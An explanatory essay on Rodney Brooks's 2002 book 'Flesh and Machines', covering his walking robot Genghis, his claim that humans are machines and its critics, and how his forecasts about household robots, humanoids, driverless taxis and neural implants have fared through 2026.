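# Rodney Brooks's "Flesh and Machines" and its forecast that humans and robots would gradually merge

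## The book, its walking robot and the claim that people are machines

*Flesh and Machines: How Robots Will Change Us* is a 2002 book by Rodney Brooks, an Australian roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Brooks describes the robots he and his students built, forecasts that robots will spread through daily life, and argues that people will take machine parts into their bodies until there is no clear difference between humans and robots. When the book appeared, he directed MIT's 230-person Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and chaired iRobot, a company he had helped found, according to Salon's interview about the book, *Flesh, robots and God* (2002). iRobot had 120 people, according to the biographical note to Brooks's talk *Beyond Computation* (2002), and had not yet released the Roomba, its robot vacuum cleaner.

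The USI Library catalogue lists ten chapters, from "Dances with machines" and "The quest for an artificial creature" to "We are special", "We are not special", "Them and us" and "Us as them". *More machine than flesh*, a fairly critical review essay (Johnson, 2003), divides them into the history of artificial intelligence and Brooks's part in it, the near future of robots, and the difference between humans and machines, which the merger is supposed to dissolve. In the opening chapter, which the bookseller Biblio reproduces, Brooks writes that humans alone on Earth have syntax and technology, then adds "For now." He expects two revolutions to arrive almost together. Robotics will produce machines that amount to artificial creatures, and biotechnology will change what both bodies and machines are made of, so that each comes to resemble the other.

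That last step depends on what a person is. If a person is already a kind of machine, putting silicon into a human body combines parts from two machines, and nothing essential is lost. Brooks believes that people are machines, and he relies on a six-legged walking robot named Genghis to make this view plausible.

### A robot that walks without a plan

Many roboticists of the 1980s built machines that made a detailed internal model of the room, computed a path through it, moved a few inches and started again. Brooks wanted robots that worked without such a model. He thought they needed to be situated and embodied, and Brian Short quotes the book's definitions of both terms in a review printed beneath Bortz's *Review of Flesh and Machines*. A situated robot deals through its sensors with "the here and now of the world" rather than with abstract descriptions. An embodied robot has a physical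 body and experiences the world at least partly through the world's effects on that body. A machine can have one property without the other. An airline booking system is situated because it responds to live requests, but it has no body. A factory arm that repeats a fixed spraying motion is embodied but not situated, because it does not adjust to what is in front of it.

Genghis, the book's walking robot, is about 35 centimetres long and weighs about a kilogram. Brooks (1989) described its full design in *A Robot that Walks*. Each leg is a rigid stick with two model-aircraft motors at the shoulder, one to swing it back and forth and one to lift it. The robot has two whiskers, two tilt sensors, a crude gauge of the force on each motor and six infrared sensors that detect moving warm bodies. Its working memory is about one kilobyte.

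Brooks controlled all this with augmented finite state machines. Each is a very small program with a few registers (slots that hold a number), some timers and a handful of states, and it switches state when a message arrives or a timer runs out. The only information it gets from the rest of the robot is the numbers that reach its registers. In this layered design, called the subsumption architecture, Brooks added behaviours by wiring new machines into the existing network without changing the old ones. A new machine can block the messages on an old wire, with or without substituting its own. The block lasts only two clock ticks of 0.04 seconds each, so the new machine has to keep sending messages to stay in control. When it stops, the older behaviour resumes.

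Standing takes two machines per leg, each of which holds a target position for one motor and sends the motor there. Walking takes three more per leg, plus two that serve the whole body:

- One machine on each leg puts the leg down whenever it is up.
- A second swings the leg forward whenever it is up.
- A third lifts the leg when a trigger message arrives.
- One shared machine adds up the swing angles of all six legs and nudges the legs to bring the sum back towards zero.
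- The other shared machine sends out the triggers in a rhythm, for example to three legs at once every 1.2 seconds.

A step begins when a trigger lifts a leg. Because the leg is up, it swings forward. The sum of the angles is now too far forward, so the balancing machine nudges the other legs back, and since their feet are on the ground, the body moves ahead. The raised leg then comes down. None of these 32 machines stores a route or a picture of the ground.

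This version walks, but it pitches and rolls badly over obstacles. Brooks's next layers ease a leg off when the force on it is too high, lift it higher on the next step if something resisted its forward swing, and raise the front legs early when a whisker touches something. *Flesh and Machines*, Wayner's (2002) review of the book for the technology site Slashdot, gives one such rule from the book's appendix, which does nothing if the force on a motor is below 7 and reduces it by three if it is above 11. On a test course with a single five-centimetre obstacle, force balancing cut the standard deviation of the pitch readings from about 3.6 to 2.3, and two more machines that correct for steep pitch brought it to about 1.9.

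Following a person takes only three more machines. Two of them hold back the walking triggers unless the infrared sensors detect movement, so the robot stands still until somebody passes. The third shortens the backward swing of the legs on the side where the movement is, which turns the robot toward it. With 57 machines in all (eight on each leg, four tied to particular legs and five shared), Genghis could follow someone walking slowly.

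Brooks concluded that coherent behaviour can arise from many independent reflexes, and pointed out that none of the messages reaching the leg circuits refers to following anybody. His conclusion seems right, and the result is striking for so little machinery. But Brooks wired the network by hand, one layer at a time, with the finished behaviour in mind. The experiment therefore shows that a robot can follow a person without an internal plan, but not how far such networks can grow. Wayner reports the standard criticism that they do not scale, and notes that Brooks calls Genghis his most satisfying robot although it was one of his first.

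### From Genghis to people

Brooks goes much further in the book than in the 1989 paper. He writes that people are much like Genghis, "somewhat more complex in quantity but not in quality". He describes the body as a machine that acts according to specifiable rules, and says the same of spouses, children and dogs. He admits that he uses the word "machine" partly to "brutalize the reader a little".

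He had already laid out the reasoning, more calmly, in a *Time* essay, *Will man-made robots rise up and demand their rights?* (Brooks, 2000). The essay starts from the premise that humans consist of organic molecules whose interactions a large enough computer could model, perhaps with some randomness from quantum mechanics. In this view, humans are machines that want things, have emotions and are conscious, so people could in principle build other such machines out of different materials. Brooks told Salon that people may not be clever enough to do it, just as nobody expects a raccoon to build a robot raccoon even though it has good hands.

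Brooks argues that people resist the idea that they are machines because it is the latest in a long series of challenges to their belief that they are special. Copernicus and Galileo took the Earth out of the centre of the universe, and Darwin made humans relatives of the other animals. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Brooks Forecasts Future of Robotic Technology* (2005) reported a lecture in which he added genetics, since humans share the mechanism of DNA with yeast and have fewer genes than a potato. In his account, emotion is the last thing people point to as setting them apart from machines. He recalls that when the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, Kasparov consoled himself that at least it had not enjoyed winning.

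The history reasonably explains why people might resist a true claim about themselves, but it doesn't show that this claim is true, since people have also resisted plenty of false ones. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had his own forecast of a merger between humans and machines, also doubted the lesson drawn from this history. In *Review of Flesh and Machines*, Kurzweil (2002) observed that humans are the only species to face a challenge from a process they started themselves, which makes them special in one respect.

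Stephen Talbott, who edited a newsletter on technology and responsibility, attacks the premise directly in *Flesh and Machines: The Mere Assertions of Rodney Brooks* (2003). He criticizes Brooks's appeal to molecular biology, whose central tenet, according to Brooks, is that molecular interactions are "all there is". Talbott calls this an argument from ignorance. He argues that if explanation runs from the bottom up, it has to begin with quantum physics, and physicists long ago gave up describing any machine at that level. If Brooks prefers to begin with molecules, he needs to explain why he chose that level and not, say, the living organism. Talbott also argues that molecules do not settle the old questions of how an organism keeps its order and gets its form, because the same questions arise inside the cell, for instance in the way proteins fold.

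The quantum point is the weaker part of this criticism. Brooks uses "machine" to mean something that acts by specifiable rules, and quantum mechanics has rules, even if they yield only probabilities. The problem of order and form is real, but an unsolved question about molecules is not evidence that anything else is at work. Talbott seems largely right on the main charge, though. Brooks told Salon that he was "hypothesizing", and that he thought most biologists hypothesise the same. The hypothesis is respectable and a great deal of successful biology supports it, but in the passages Talbott quotes, Brooks states it as settled fact several times over three pages.

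Talbott also objects to how Brooks treats the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. In the 1960s Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the patient's statements back into questions and prompts. He was shocked that people took it so seriously and that some psychiatrists saw a future for such therapy. He asked what image of a patient a psychiatrist could have if he saw himself as an information processor following rules. Brooks quotes this one remark, calls it "nonsensical" and says Weizenbaum "could not bear the thought" that humans were no more than machines. Talbott replies that Brooks has no basis for this claim about Weizenbaum's feelings and never addresses the arguments in Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. The complaint is a good one, but Talbott weakens it by speculating about motives himself. With what he admits is "some mischief",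 he draws on Carl Jung to trace talk of "mere machines" to a sense of inferiority.

Brooks's reasoning has a separate gap. Even if people consist only of molecules, it does not follow that they are the same sort of machine as Genghis. A person could be entirely material and still work on some principle that no network of simple reflexes contains. Brooks took this possibility seriously enough to change his research.

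### "The juice"

Late in the book, Brooks concedes that his robots fall short of living things and that he does not know why. He calls the missing ingredient "the juice". As Johnson notes, Brooks admits that this does not sound very scientific, but he is betting that the ingredient is something "already staring at us" that nobody has recognised.

Brooks made the scientific case a year earlier in a *Nature* article, *The relationship between matter and life* (Brooks, 2001). Engineers can predict how fluids, materials and planets behave, he wrote, but their models of living systems never work as well as the real thing. He considered four explanations. The first three are that researchers have a few parameters wrong, that their models are too simple, or that they lack computing power, and none of these would mean that something fundamental is missing. The fourth is that the models leave out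 something nobody has yet imagined, much as a simulation of falling objects that ignored mass would look fine until two of them collided.

The missing thing could be new physics, an idea Brooks associates with Roger Penrose and David Chalmers, who proposed versions of it to explain consciousness. He has more hope for new mathematics. He imagines a society that never invented the computer finding a working one. Its scientists could measure the signals inside for years, but he suspects they couldn't explain them without reinventing the notion of computation. In *Beyond Computation* he compares the field to astronomy before calculus, when people could describe the planets' motions but had no good model of them. By then he had moved his research from humanoid robots to the difference between living and non-living matter.

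Brooks can hold this view without believing in a soul or a life force. An undiscovered piece of mathematics would leave his materialism intact, and in the *Time* essay he had mocked the idea of a new fundamental ingredient as an "elixir of life". In a much later talk, *The Cul-de-Sac of the Computational Metaphor*, he still introduces himself as a materialist reductionist. But if living things depend on an organising principle that his robots lack, then the difference between Genghis and a person is one of quality after all, at least until somebody finds the principle and builds it into a robot.

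How much is missing remains unclear. In 2001, Brooks thought it unlikely that the trouble was a matter of parameters, such as using neural networks with three layers where five would do, and he suggested that object recognition might need a new principle. Later results went against him on object recognition. From 2012 onwards, networks with more layers, more data and far more computing power learned to recognise everyday objects in photographs. However, nobody has built a living machine, and in *What is it that makes something alive?* Brooks takes this as evidence that nobody understands what makes matter alive.

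Kurzweil found the juice much less mysterious than Brooks did. He wrote that scientists already know some of the principles, including self-organisation and massive parallelism, and will learn the rest by reverse engineering the brain from its structure and activity. Brooks had objected in the book that Kurzweil neglects the hormones and neurotransmitters that bathe the brain, and the role of the body. Kurzweil answered that these chemicals carry little information and are easier to model than neurons. He added that a roboticist should know how to supply a body, and that the body could also be a virtual one in a virtual environment.

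Brooks and Kurzweil disagree here about method as well as prospects. Brooks's stranded scientists are in effect reverse engineers, and he uses them to argue that measurements do not help much without the right concept. Kurzweil expects the concept to come out of the measurements. On virtual bodies, Brooks notes in *Nature* that physical matter does things on its own that take a lot of computation to simulate. A cell membrane, for example, settles into its shape under the forces between molecules, while a simulation has to calculate that continuously. This makes a virtual body hard to compute and perhaps crude, but it doesn't rule one out, and neither of them could say how faithful the simulation has to be.

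### Kismet, and companions without bodies

Brooks's laboratory had much better evidence about whether people treat a machine as if it had feelings than about whether it has them. The main evidence came from Kismet, a robot head with large ears and a mobile face that Brooks's colleague Cynthia Breazeal built for social interaction. The Cornell Daily Sun reports that the robot's emotional state was a point in a three-dimensional space, which determined its expression and reactions. Kismet responded to tone of voice but did not understand words. It smiled at warm praise, and it lowered its head and drooped its ears when scolded.

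Visitors talked to Kismet anyway. In a video that Breazeal has shown in a talk, a man holds up his watch for the robot, explains that his girlfriend gave it to him and adds that he nearly lost it that week. Another recording seemed to show Breazeal and Kismet taking turns with an eraser. Brooks told his Cornell audience that when his group thought about it, they concluded that "she was doing all the work" by supplying the cues, much as a mother does with an infant. Bortz notes that even people who know exactly how the machine works respond to it socially to some extent.

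These scenes are good evidence about people but very little evidence about Kismet. Brooks said at Cornell that he was not claiming that current robots had real emotions. He expected people to attribute emotions to robots eventually, as they had come to accept evolution, and he thought rights might follow within the century. In the *Time* essay, he says people would have to be ready to treat robots as emotional equals, and the robots would have to really want the rights. He compares the reluctance he foresees with past refusals to count Africans or Jews as persons, but acknowledges that robots differ from both.

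Brooks expected there to be several "species" of robot. People would feel more and more empathy towards some of them. Others would be appliances, because he thought people would want their household and factory robots to be as free of ethical complications as a refrigerator, which runs around the clock without anyone worrying about it.

Many people now confide in machines that have no bodies. In November 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third of them had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, but the researchers could not tell whether loneliness leads people to the chatbot, the chatbot affects their social lives, or something else explains both. About 93% of respondents had at least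 one strong in-person friendship, and in most countries those with an AI companion tended to rate the relationship as middling. A survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with chatbots.

People responded socially to Kismet, which had a face, a gaze and good timing but no grasp of language, and they also respond socially to text chatbots, which have only language. This suggests that a body can help draw out a social response but isn't required for one, which Brooks's work on embodied robots gave little reason to expect. He better anticipated where people would draw the line between themselves and machines. After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov took comfort in the thought that the computer had not enjoyed winning. Bangor University's *New report shines a light on how teenagers are using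 AI companions* (2026) found a similar distinction: 56% of the teenagers surveyed believe AI companions can think or understand, while 77% reject the idea that they can feel.

Brooks's division of robots into appliances and companions has held up less well. In the survey that Gault reports, 82% of respondents had used AI to look things up, so many of those who treat it as a companion must also use it as a reference tool. They will often use the same program for both.

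## The forecast that robots would enter daily life, and what happened

When Brooks wrote the book, he thought most people separated science-fiction robots such as R2-D2, which had language, emotions and desires, from machines such as lawn mowers and cars, which had none of these. In the opening chapter, which Biblio reproduces, he argued that this boundary would break down within twenty years, by about 2022. He expected the first breach within five years, by about 2007, and thought it would be as hard to imagine beforehand as daily use of the World Wide Web had been ten years earlier.

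The chapter's history of technology gives a fair idea of what would count as a breach, though the chapter doesn't specify it. The industrial revolution mechanised work in places built around machines. People still did the rest, from laying bricks and unloading trains to washing and cooking. Brooks expected robots to start working in these "unstructured environments", which are not arranged to suit machines. A 2002 review of the book on the religion website Beliefnet reported a more concrete forecast, in which robots that dust, do laundry and straighten the towels would be practical within 20 years. Brooks was more cautious when he spoke to Salon. He said household robots would be "tin can sorts of robots" in the short term because humanoids cost too much, and that a twenty-year time frame was "pretty hard to predict". He was also undecided about whether people would want human-shaped robots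 in their houses.

### Useful robots that could not recognise a cup

In *Lord of the Robots*, an April 2002 interview in MIT Technology Review, Brooks explained why he thought robots could spread long before they could see well. No vision system could tell a cell phone from a small clock or a piece of sushi, but many useful jobs did not require that ability. iRobot was about to sell a robot that crawled down oil wells and measured flow, pressure and water levels. Radio could not reach it and a cable was impractical at such depths, so it had to get itself out of trouble, but it never had to identify the objects in front of it.

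Indoor cleaning robots of the time could estimate where they were and which part of the floor they were cleaning, though not as well as a person could. Lawns were harder because the ground is uneven and landmarks are unreliable. According to Beliefnet, Brooks had to install radio guides around his lawn for a robot mower, which then left tufts of grass behind and beeped until somebody plugged it in.

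He also thought homes would be a mass market for robots. Beliefnet's review gives the number of American homes as 150 million and suggests that a company selling a robot to one in ten would be the next Microsoft. Brooks told Salon that 2002 was "like 1978 for home computers". He said a robot lawnmower and an Electrolux cleaning robot were already on sale and many more products would follow.

The comparison with computers is weaker than it looks, because each new household job tends to require new robot hardware as well as new software. An owner could give a home computer a new job by loading a new program. Better software can help a floor-cleaning robot clean better, but it can't enable a machine built with wheels and brushes to fold laundry. Robots therefore take on new uses much more slowly than computers did.

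### The Roomba and the robots that followed

iRobot launched the Roomba in 2002, and it became the forecast's clearest success. Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a blog post from mid-2026, counts 55 million cleaning robots that the company has put in homes. This is a worldwide total that presumably includes replacements, but it is still several times the 15 million that was supposed to make a company the next Microsoft.

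iRobot went bankrupt anyway. It filed for Chapter 11, the American procedure for reorganising a company's debts, on 14 December 2025, according to ElevenFlo's *iRobot Corporation*. The company had agreed the plan in advance with Picea, the Chinese manufacturer that built its robots and had become its secured lender. Picea exchanged about $190 million of loan claims for all of the equity, as ElevenFlo sets out in a summary of the court docket, and the existing shareholders lost their shares. The court confirmed the plan on 22 January 2026. iRobot (2026) announced the next day that it had emerged from bankruptcy as a private company, wholly owned by Picea and still based in Massachusetts.

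People still buy such robots despite the bankruptcy. Consumers bought almost 34.2 million robots in 2025, 37% more than the year before, according to Europa Press' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), a release from the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body. The exact growth is uncertain. A 37% rise implies sales of about 25 million in 2024, but the federation's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) gives 20.1 million for that year. The federation surveys a different sample of suppliers each time and strongly discourages comparisons between its reports. Two years of consumer robot sales at the 2025 rate would exceed the total number of cleaning robots iRobot has ever sold.

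Almost all of these robots do the kind of job Brooks picked out in 2002. In 2024, robots for domestic tasks made up 97% of consumer robot sales, while the federation recorded only 536 sales of robots for care at home. Businesses bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025. Nearly half move goods, and the professional cleaning robots mostly clean floors.

Brooks's argument about niches has held up very well, and his five-year thesis much less so. People could buy a robot vacuum cleaner by 2007, but Electrolux was already selling one in Sweden when the book came out, so such a product was hardly unimaginable. The twenty-year thesis did come true in one unexpected way. The chapter names syntax first among the things that fictional machines have and real ones lack, and from late 2022 millions of people were talking to chatbots that handled syntax fluently. However, these chatbots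 were programs without bodies, and the household robots of 2022 still mostly cleaned floors.

### Object recognition

Brooks was too pessimistic about object recognition. He told MIT Technology Review that he didn't think "anyone has a clue" how to solve it, that researchers probably couldn't get funding to try, and that solving it would take "an Einstein–or three" with a different way of thinking. Vision systems could track moving things and pick out faces, but unlike a two-year-old, they couldn't tell a cup from a telephone.

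Ten years later, deep learning could do much of this. Brooks (2026) explains how it works in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. A neural network has many simple units that each multiply their inputs by adjustable weights, add up the results and squeeze the total into a fixed range. During training, the network produces an answer for an image. A procedure called backpropagation compares this with the correct answer and works backwards through the layers, adjusting the weights to reduce the error. Convolutional networks can recognise a shape anywhere in the image without learning it separately for every position. The networks of 2012 had around twelve layers, up from the two or three typical of earlier networks.

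Researchers had most of the ideas behind deep learning well before 2002. Kunihiko Fukushima described convolutional networks in English in 1979, at the same Tokyo conference where Brooks first published internationally, and others had worked out backpropagation by about 1982. Researchers mostly lacked scale. Brooks now writes that deep learning "unexpectedly crushed" many other approaches to computer vision. He had seen that existing systems failed, but mistakenly took this as evidence that the right idea was missing. His mistake is interesting because he was directing the world's largest AI laboratory and had published on the problem himself.

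Better vision still has not produced a general household robot. A robot that recognises a wine glass also has to work out how to hold it without breaking it. People reach for objects they can't see, sort several small things within one hand and use their bodies to carry awkward loads. At the start of 2026, Brooks wrote that humanoid companies had shown none of this, and that their videos mostly featured slow pinch grips. The hardware has improved since. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) describes new hands for NEO, a home humanoid made by 1X, with touch sensors and control over how hard they grip. NEO still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

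Robots that can care for elderly people are further off. In mid-2026 Brooks knew of no robot, even one built for a single task, that could repeatedly and reliably help someone elderly get out of bed, wash or use the toilet.

### Working through a robot from far away

Brooks's nearer-term plan was to have people elsewhere supply the judgement for jobs that machines could do physically but not mentally. In teleoperation, as Beliefnet describes it, the operator sits at a control panel, sees through the robot's cameras and wears gloves that control its hands. The robot can then do carpentry or collect garbage without understanding either task. Brooks called this "the killer app for robots in the short term", because people could do physical work from anywhere in the world.

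This would greatly affect wages. In the review's example, operators in Bangalore earn $1 an hour building houses in an American suburb, where a framing carpenter earns $12. Rich countries would benefit from cheap foreign labour without admitting any immigrants. Brooks also expected robots to replace housecleaners, hospital orderlies and busboys, whose jobs are often the first that poor people and immigrants can get.

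Household teleoperation arrived about 23 years after the book. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for NEO at $20,000, or $499 a month with a six-month commitment. Fortune (2025) reported that the robot can unload a dishwasher and water plants but sometimes falls over, and that it did none of the tasks autonomously when a Wall Street Journal reporter tried it. By 2026, 1X had started full production in California and planned to deliver the first robots to private customers by the end of the year, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*.

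Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for Neo Home Robot* reports that the operators are in the United States, not Bangalore, and that 1X defends the arrangement as a way to train the robot to work on its own. Brooks expected remote labour to be valuable in itself, whereas 1X treats it as a temporary cost. The rental price may explain the difference. If an operator costs $20 an hour, $499 pays for about 25 hours a month, with nothing left over for the robot. The company therefore needs either a robot that does most of the work alone or much cheaper operators. Brooks's forecast of low-wage remote operators could still come true if autonomy takes longer than 1X hopes.

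### Driverless taxis, and how Brooks scores himself

In a 2002 interview with Salon, Brooks mentioned cars only briefly, saying that carmakers planned models for 2005 and 2006 that would sense the road and the driver and correct some mistakes. He did not predict in that interview that people would soon ride in driverless cars, yet driverless taxis are now probably the best example of robots at work in an unstructured environment. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, served five major American cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. Amazon's Zoox is a distant second.

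People still help these cars. Brooks describes three groups at Waymo: agents whom passengers can call, staff who can remotely send a car instructions, such as to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers who go out to close a door left open. A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how much the service relies on such help. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many sent requests at once that replies were delayed and stationary cars blocked intersections. In May 2026, Waymo took its cars off freeways after several safety incidents, and on 4 July they caused traffic jams that lasted for hours.

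Even so, Waymo's cars depend on people much less than a robot does when an operator moves its hands. The cars do nearly all the driving and send requests for human help with the exceptions. Brooks is right that this falls short of what companies originally promised, but passengers ride without a driver, which already changes daily life where the service runs.

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year. In January 2026 he judged that overall they had held up well but were a little too optimistic. In mid-2026 he scored seven of them early, including his prediction that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. He counted it as correct because Waymo would have to go from ten cities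 to fifty in a single year.

That seems a safe call, but the format favours a sceptic. A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event happens before the date Brooks gave, and it counts as correct if the event never happens. He also wants to claim accuracy when something that looks like the predicted achievement arrives early but relies on people behind the scenes, a category he calls "hemming and hawing". In 2018, for example, he predicted that a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, even in a limited part of one major city, would arrive no earlier than 2032. Waymo already seems to offer something very close to this. For the fifty-city prediction, Brooks agreed to count services with remote human help, and by that standard his 2032 date looks too late.

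The 2018 list also in effect revises the book's forecast. In 2002 Brooks had expected practical household robots by about 2022. The 2018 list includes a robot that can get around "just about any US home", with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture. He expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. The two descriptions differ, but a robot that fetches the newspaper and puts away the towels would need most of the same abilities.

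### Humanoids in the home

By mid-2026, Brooks thought even his 2030 and 2035 dates might be too early, because no laboratory had demonstrated such a robot. He dismissed the videos as "humanoid theater", filmed in homes with wide, clear walkways and nobody around.

Brooks has unusual experience with humanlike robots. His MIT group began building a humanoid called Cog in 1992, and his company Rethink Robotics later delivered thousands of robots with humanlike upper bodies to factories. He also has a commercial interest, since his current company, Robust AI, makes mobile robots that work in warehouses and factories without remote operators.

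His main doubts are about robots' hands and legs. He predicts that deployed robots' dexterity will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036, because developers are collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing from it. A walking robot must balance actively, so an emergency stop that cuts its power may make it fall on someone. He estimates that the danger grows with roughly the cube of the robot's weight, so a robot twice as heavy would be about eight times as dangerous. Manufacturers can make lighter robots, but a light robot can't support an elderly person getting out of bed.

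Some of his other objections have dated quickly or were too sweeping. In January 2026 he wrote that humanoids have a battery life of minutes rather than hours, but Fortune had already reported four hours for NEO. He also wrote that they could do none of the things a person can do. In September, after his mid-year post, the Californian company Figure published much better results. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that Figure's humanoids succeeded in 56% of their trials in 30 unfamiliar homes. They tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. A version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour succeeded in 9%.

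This is the best evidence against Brooks so far. The robots worked in unfamiliar homes, which answers part of his complaint about film sets, and the jump from 9% to 56% suggests that at least some of the data is the right kind. But making a bed and tidying a living room do not test whether a robot can manage stairs or help a frail person stand. A success rate of 56% is also low for a servant. If failures were independent, a robot with three such chores would finish all of them less than a fifth of the time. Still, a gain this large from one dataset makes a forecast of "pathetic" dexterity beyond 2036 look overconfident.

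Sales are also growing quickly. The federation counted about 7,000 full-size humanoids sold for commercial and professional work in 2025, and said most applications were specialised and often needed teleoperation. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, counted over 38,000 humanoid shipments of all kinds in the first three quarters of 2026, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the recent growth, so many of these robots are at least partly for display.

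Companies that sell humanoids for ordinary labour have had less success. Agility Robotics, which in November 2026 became the first American-listed company to make only humanoids, sold no robots in the first half of that year and had revenue of $174,362, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). But it has a $300 million order from a related party for 1,000 robots, to ship from 2027. LinkerBot's founder, Alex Zhou, estimated that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide in 2025 but that only a few thousand were working.

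Manufacturers expect humanoid robots to reach homes soon. Poultney (2026), in *Xpeng humanoid robot makes 'ominous' public debut*, reports that the co-president of the Chinese carmaker Xpeng said in November 2026 that its humanoid would be in homes in "one to two years". Brooks expects the meaning of the word "humanoid" to change first. He thinks the successful machines will have wheels instead of legs, one to three arms, and often simple grippers instead of hands, and that each kind will do a specialised job. That would fit his 2002 argument about niches, which has been the more accurate of his two forecasts about robots in the home.

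## The forecast that people would merge with machines through implants, and what happened

In a 2002 interview with MIT Technology Review, Brooks said that "over the next 30 years or so" people would put more and more robotic technology into their bodies, and engineers would start building robots from biological materials. His timeline for the merger therefore runs to about 2032.

Brooks was vaguer about the most striking part of the forecast. He told Salon that his children might rebel against him with a tongue stud, but their own children would rebel by getting a wireless Internet implant and messaging friends while seeming to listen to their parents. He called this "fairly inevitable". His grandchildren would probably be teenagers in the 2030s or 2040s, so the thirty years could pass before anyone could say he was wrong. In the book's ending, as Bortz describes it, implants give ordinary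 people extraordinary senses, and even telepathy and telekinesis through the Internet.

### From deaf patients to entrance exams

Brooks gave his reasoning in *People are Morphing into Machines* (Brooks, 2000), a short essay for the website Edge. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Neural implants, which exchange electrical signals with nerves or the brain, restore lost abilities. Thousands of deaf people already had cochlear implants, and trials of retinal chips had begun.
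2. Surgery on the body becomes ordinary. Brooks worried that he was missing out with his heavy glasses while everyone else went to the mall for laser eye surgery.
3. Healthy people adopt implants for enhancement, which means gaining abilities that people normally lack. Examiners might "fairly soon" have to stop pupils from switching on their Internet implants during the SAT, the US college entrance test.
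4. Competition makes enhancement nearly compulsory. Pupils without an implant would have little chance in a new Internet version of the test.

Brooks expected some cultures to adopt implants faster than others, and noted that organ transplants were routine in the United States but unacceptable in Japan. In *The Robot Invasion Is Coming—and That's a Good Thing*, written for *Discover* magazine's 30th anniversary, he added that his generation, the baby boomers, would want replacements for body parts as they wore out. He also predicted an "Augmented Olympics".

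The argument's weakest step is from ordinary surgery to enhancement. Laser eye surgery takes minutes and leaves no device to power, repair or replace. It also mostly gives people normal eyesight, so its popularity is poor evidence that healthy people would accept a permanent implant to become better than normal.

The claim about competition is more plausible. In a Pew Research Center survey (2022), six in ten American adults thought most people would feel pressure to get a brain chip if the chips became widespread. But this pressure can't start the spread of implants, because it depends on many people already having them.

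### Hearing, sight and legs

Implants have gone furthest in restoring hearing. A cochlear implant converts sound into electrical signals and delivers them to the auditory nerve, bypassing the damaged hair cells of the inner ear. Brooks spoke of tens of thousands of users in 2002. More than a million people have now received one, according to the Broad Institute's *2026 Merkin Prize in Biomedical Technology awarded to pioneers* (2026). The technology was already mature when Brooks wrote, since surgeons had implanted the first multichannel devices in 1977 and 1978.

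Most people who could use a cochlear implant still don't have one. D'Haese, Van de Heyning and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in Adult Cochlear Implant Access and Uptake Across Ten Years*, estimated that only 2.5% of profoundly deaf people worldwide had one in 2019, and no more than 20% in most rich countries. These figures are rough because some of the national totals came from internet searches. The lead author also works for MED-EL, which makes the devices. By contrast, about 75% of people with the most severe hearing loss use hearing aids.

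Cost is part of the explanation. *Equitable access to cochlear implants* puts the American price without insurance at $40,000 to $60,000. But D'Haese and colleagues cite earlier research that found fewer than 10% of eligible adults had implants in six developed countries, including some where the government pays. Fear of surgery was one reason, and many professionals didn't know whom to refer. Among children, uptake approaches 100% in some countries. This gives a little support to Brooks's generational story, because families do accept neural implants for children when the benefit is large and the health system offers them. The adult figures are discouraging for enhancement, though, because if many deaf adults go without a proven implant, healthy adults will presumably want a very large benefit before they agree to surgery.

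Retinal implants have fared worse. The Californian company Second Sight began selling its Argus II in Europe in 2011 and in the United States in 2013. A camera on a pair of glasses sent a crude picture to 60 electrodes on the retina, and users saw patches of light. About 350 people got one. The company stopped making it in 2019 and nearly went out of business the next year, leaving its customers with ageing implants and nobody to repair them.

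PRIMA, a newer device, is a chip two millimetres square that a surgeon places under the retina. Special glasses project near-infrared light onto the chip, which converts the light into electrical signals for the surviving cells. The device is meant for people with geographic atrophy, a late stage of macular degeneration that destroys central vision. *Subretinal Photovoltaic Implant to Restore Vision in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (2025) reported a trial in which 38 people received the chip. Of the 32 whom the researchers could test after a year, 26 had improved by at least 0.2 logMAR, or ten letters on a standard eye chart. Nineteen people had a total of 26 serious adverse events. Most of these occurred within two months of surgery, and nearly all of those early ones cleared up within another two months.

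The improvement is real but modest in everyday terms. Retinal Physician's *PRIMA implant shows clinical potential* gives the average final acuity as around 20/400, which is well within the American definition of legal blindness. The trial had no control group, and the glasses can magnify text, so it's unclear how much of the gain an ordinary magnifier would have given.

The three-year results are probably not as good as they look. Science Corporation's *Science Corp. Announces Long-Term (36 Months) Results of PRIMA BCI Clinical Trial* (2026) reports an average gain of 29 letters, up from 24.5 after one year. But the company could assess the vision of only 18 of the 38 recipients. People who benefited may have been more likely to return for testing, which alone could explain the rise. Still, the results suggest that the chip can keep working for three years, at least in some people.

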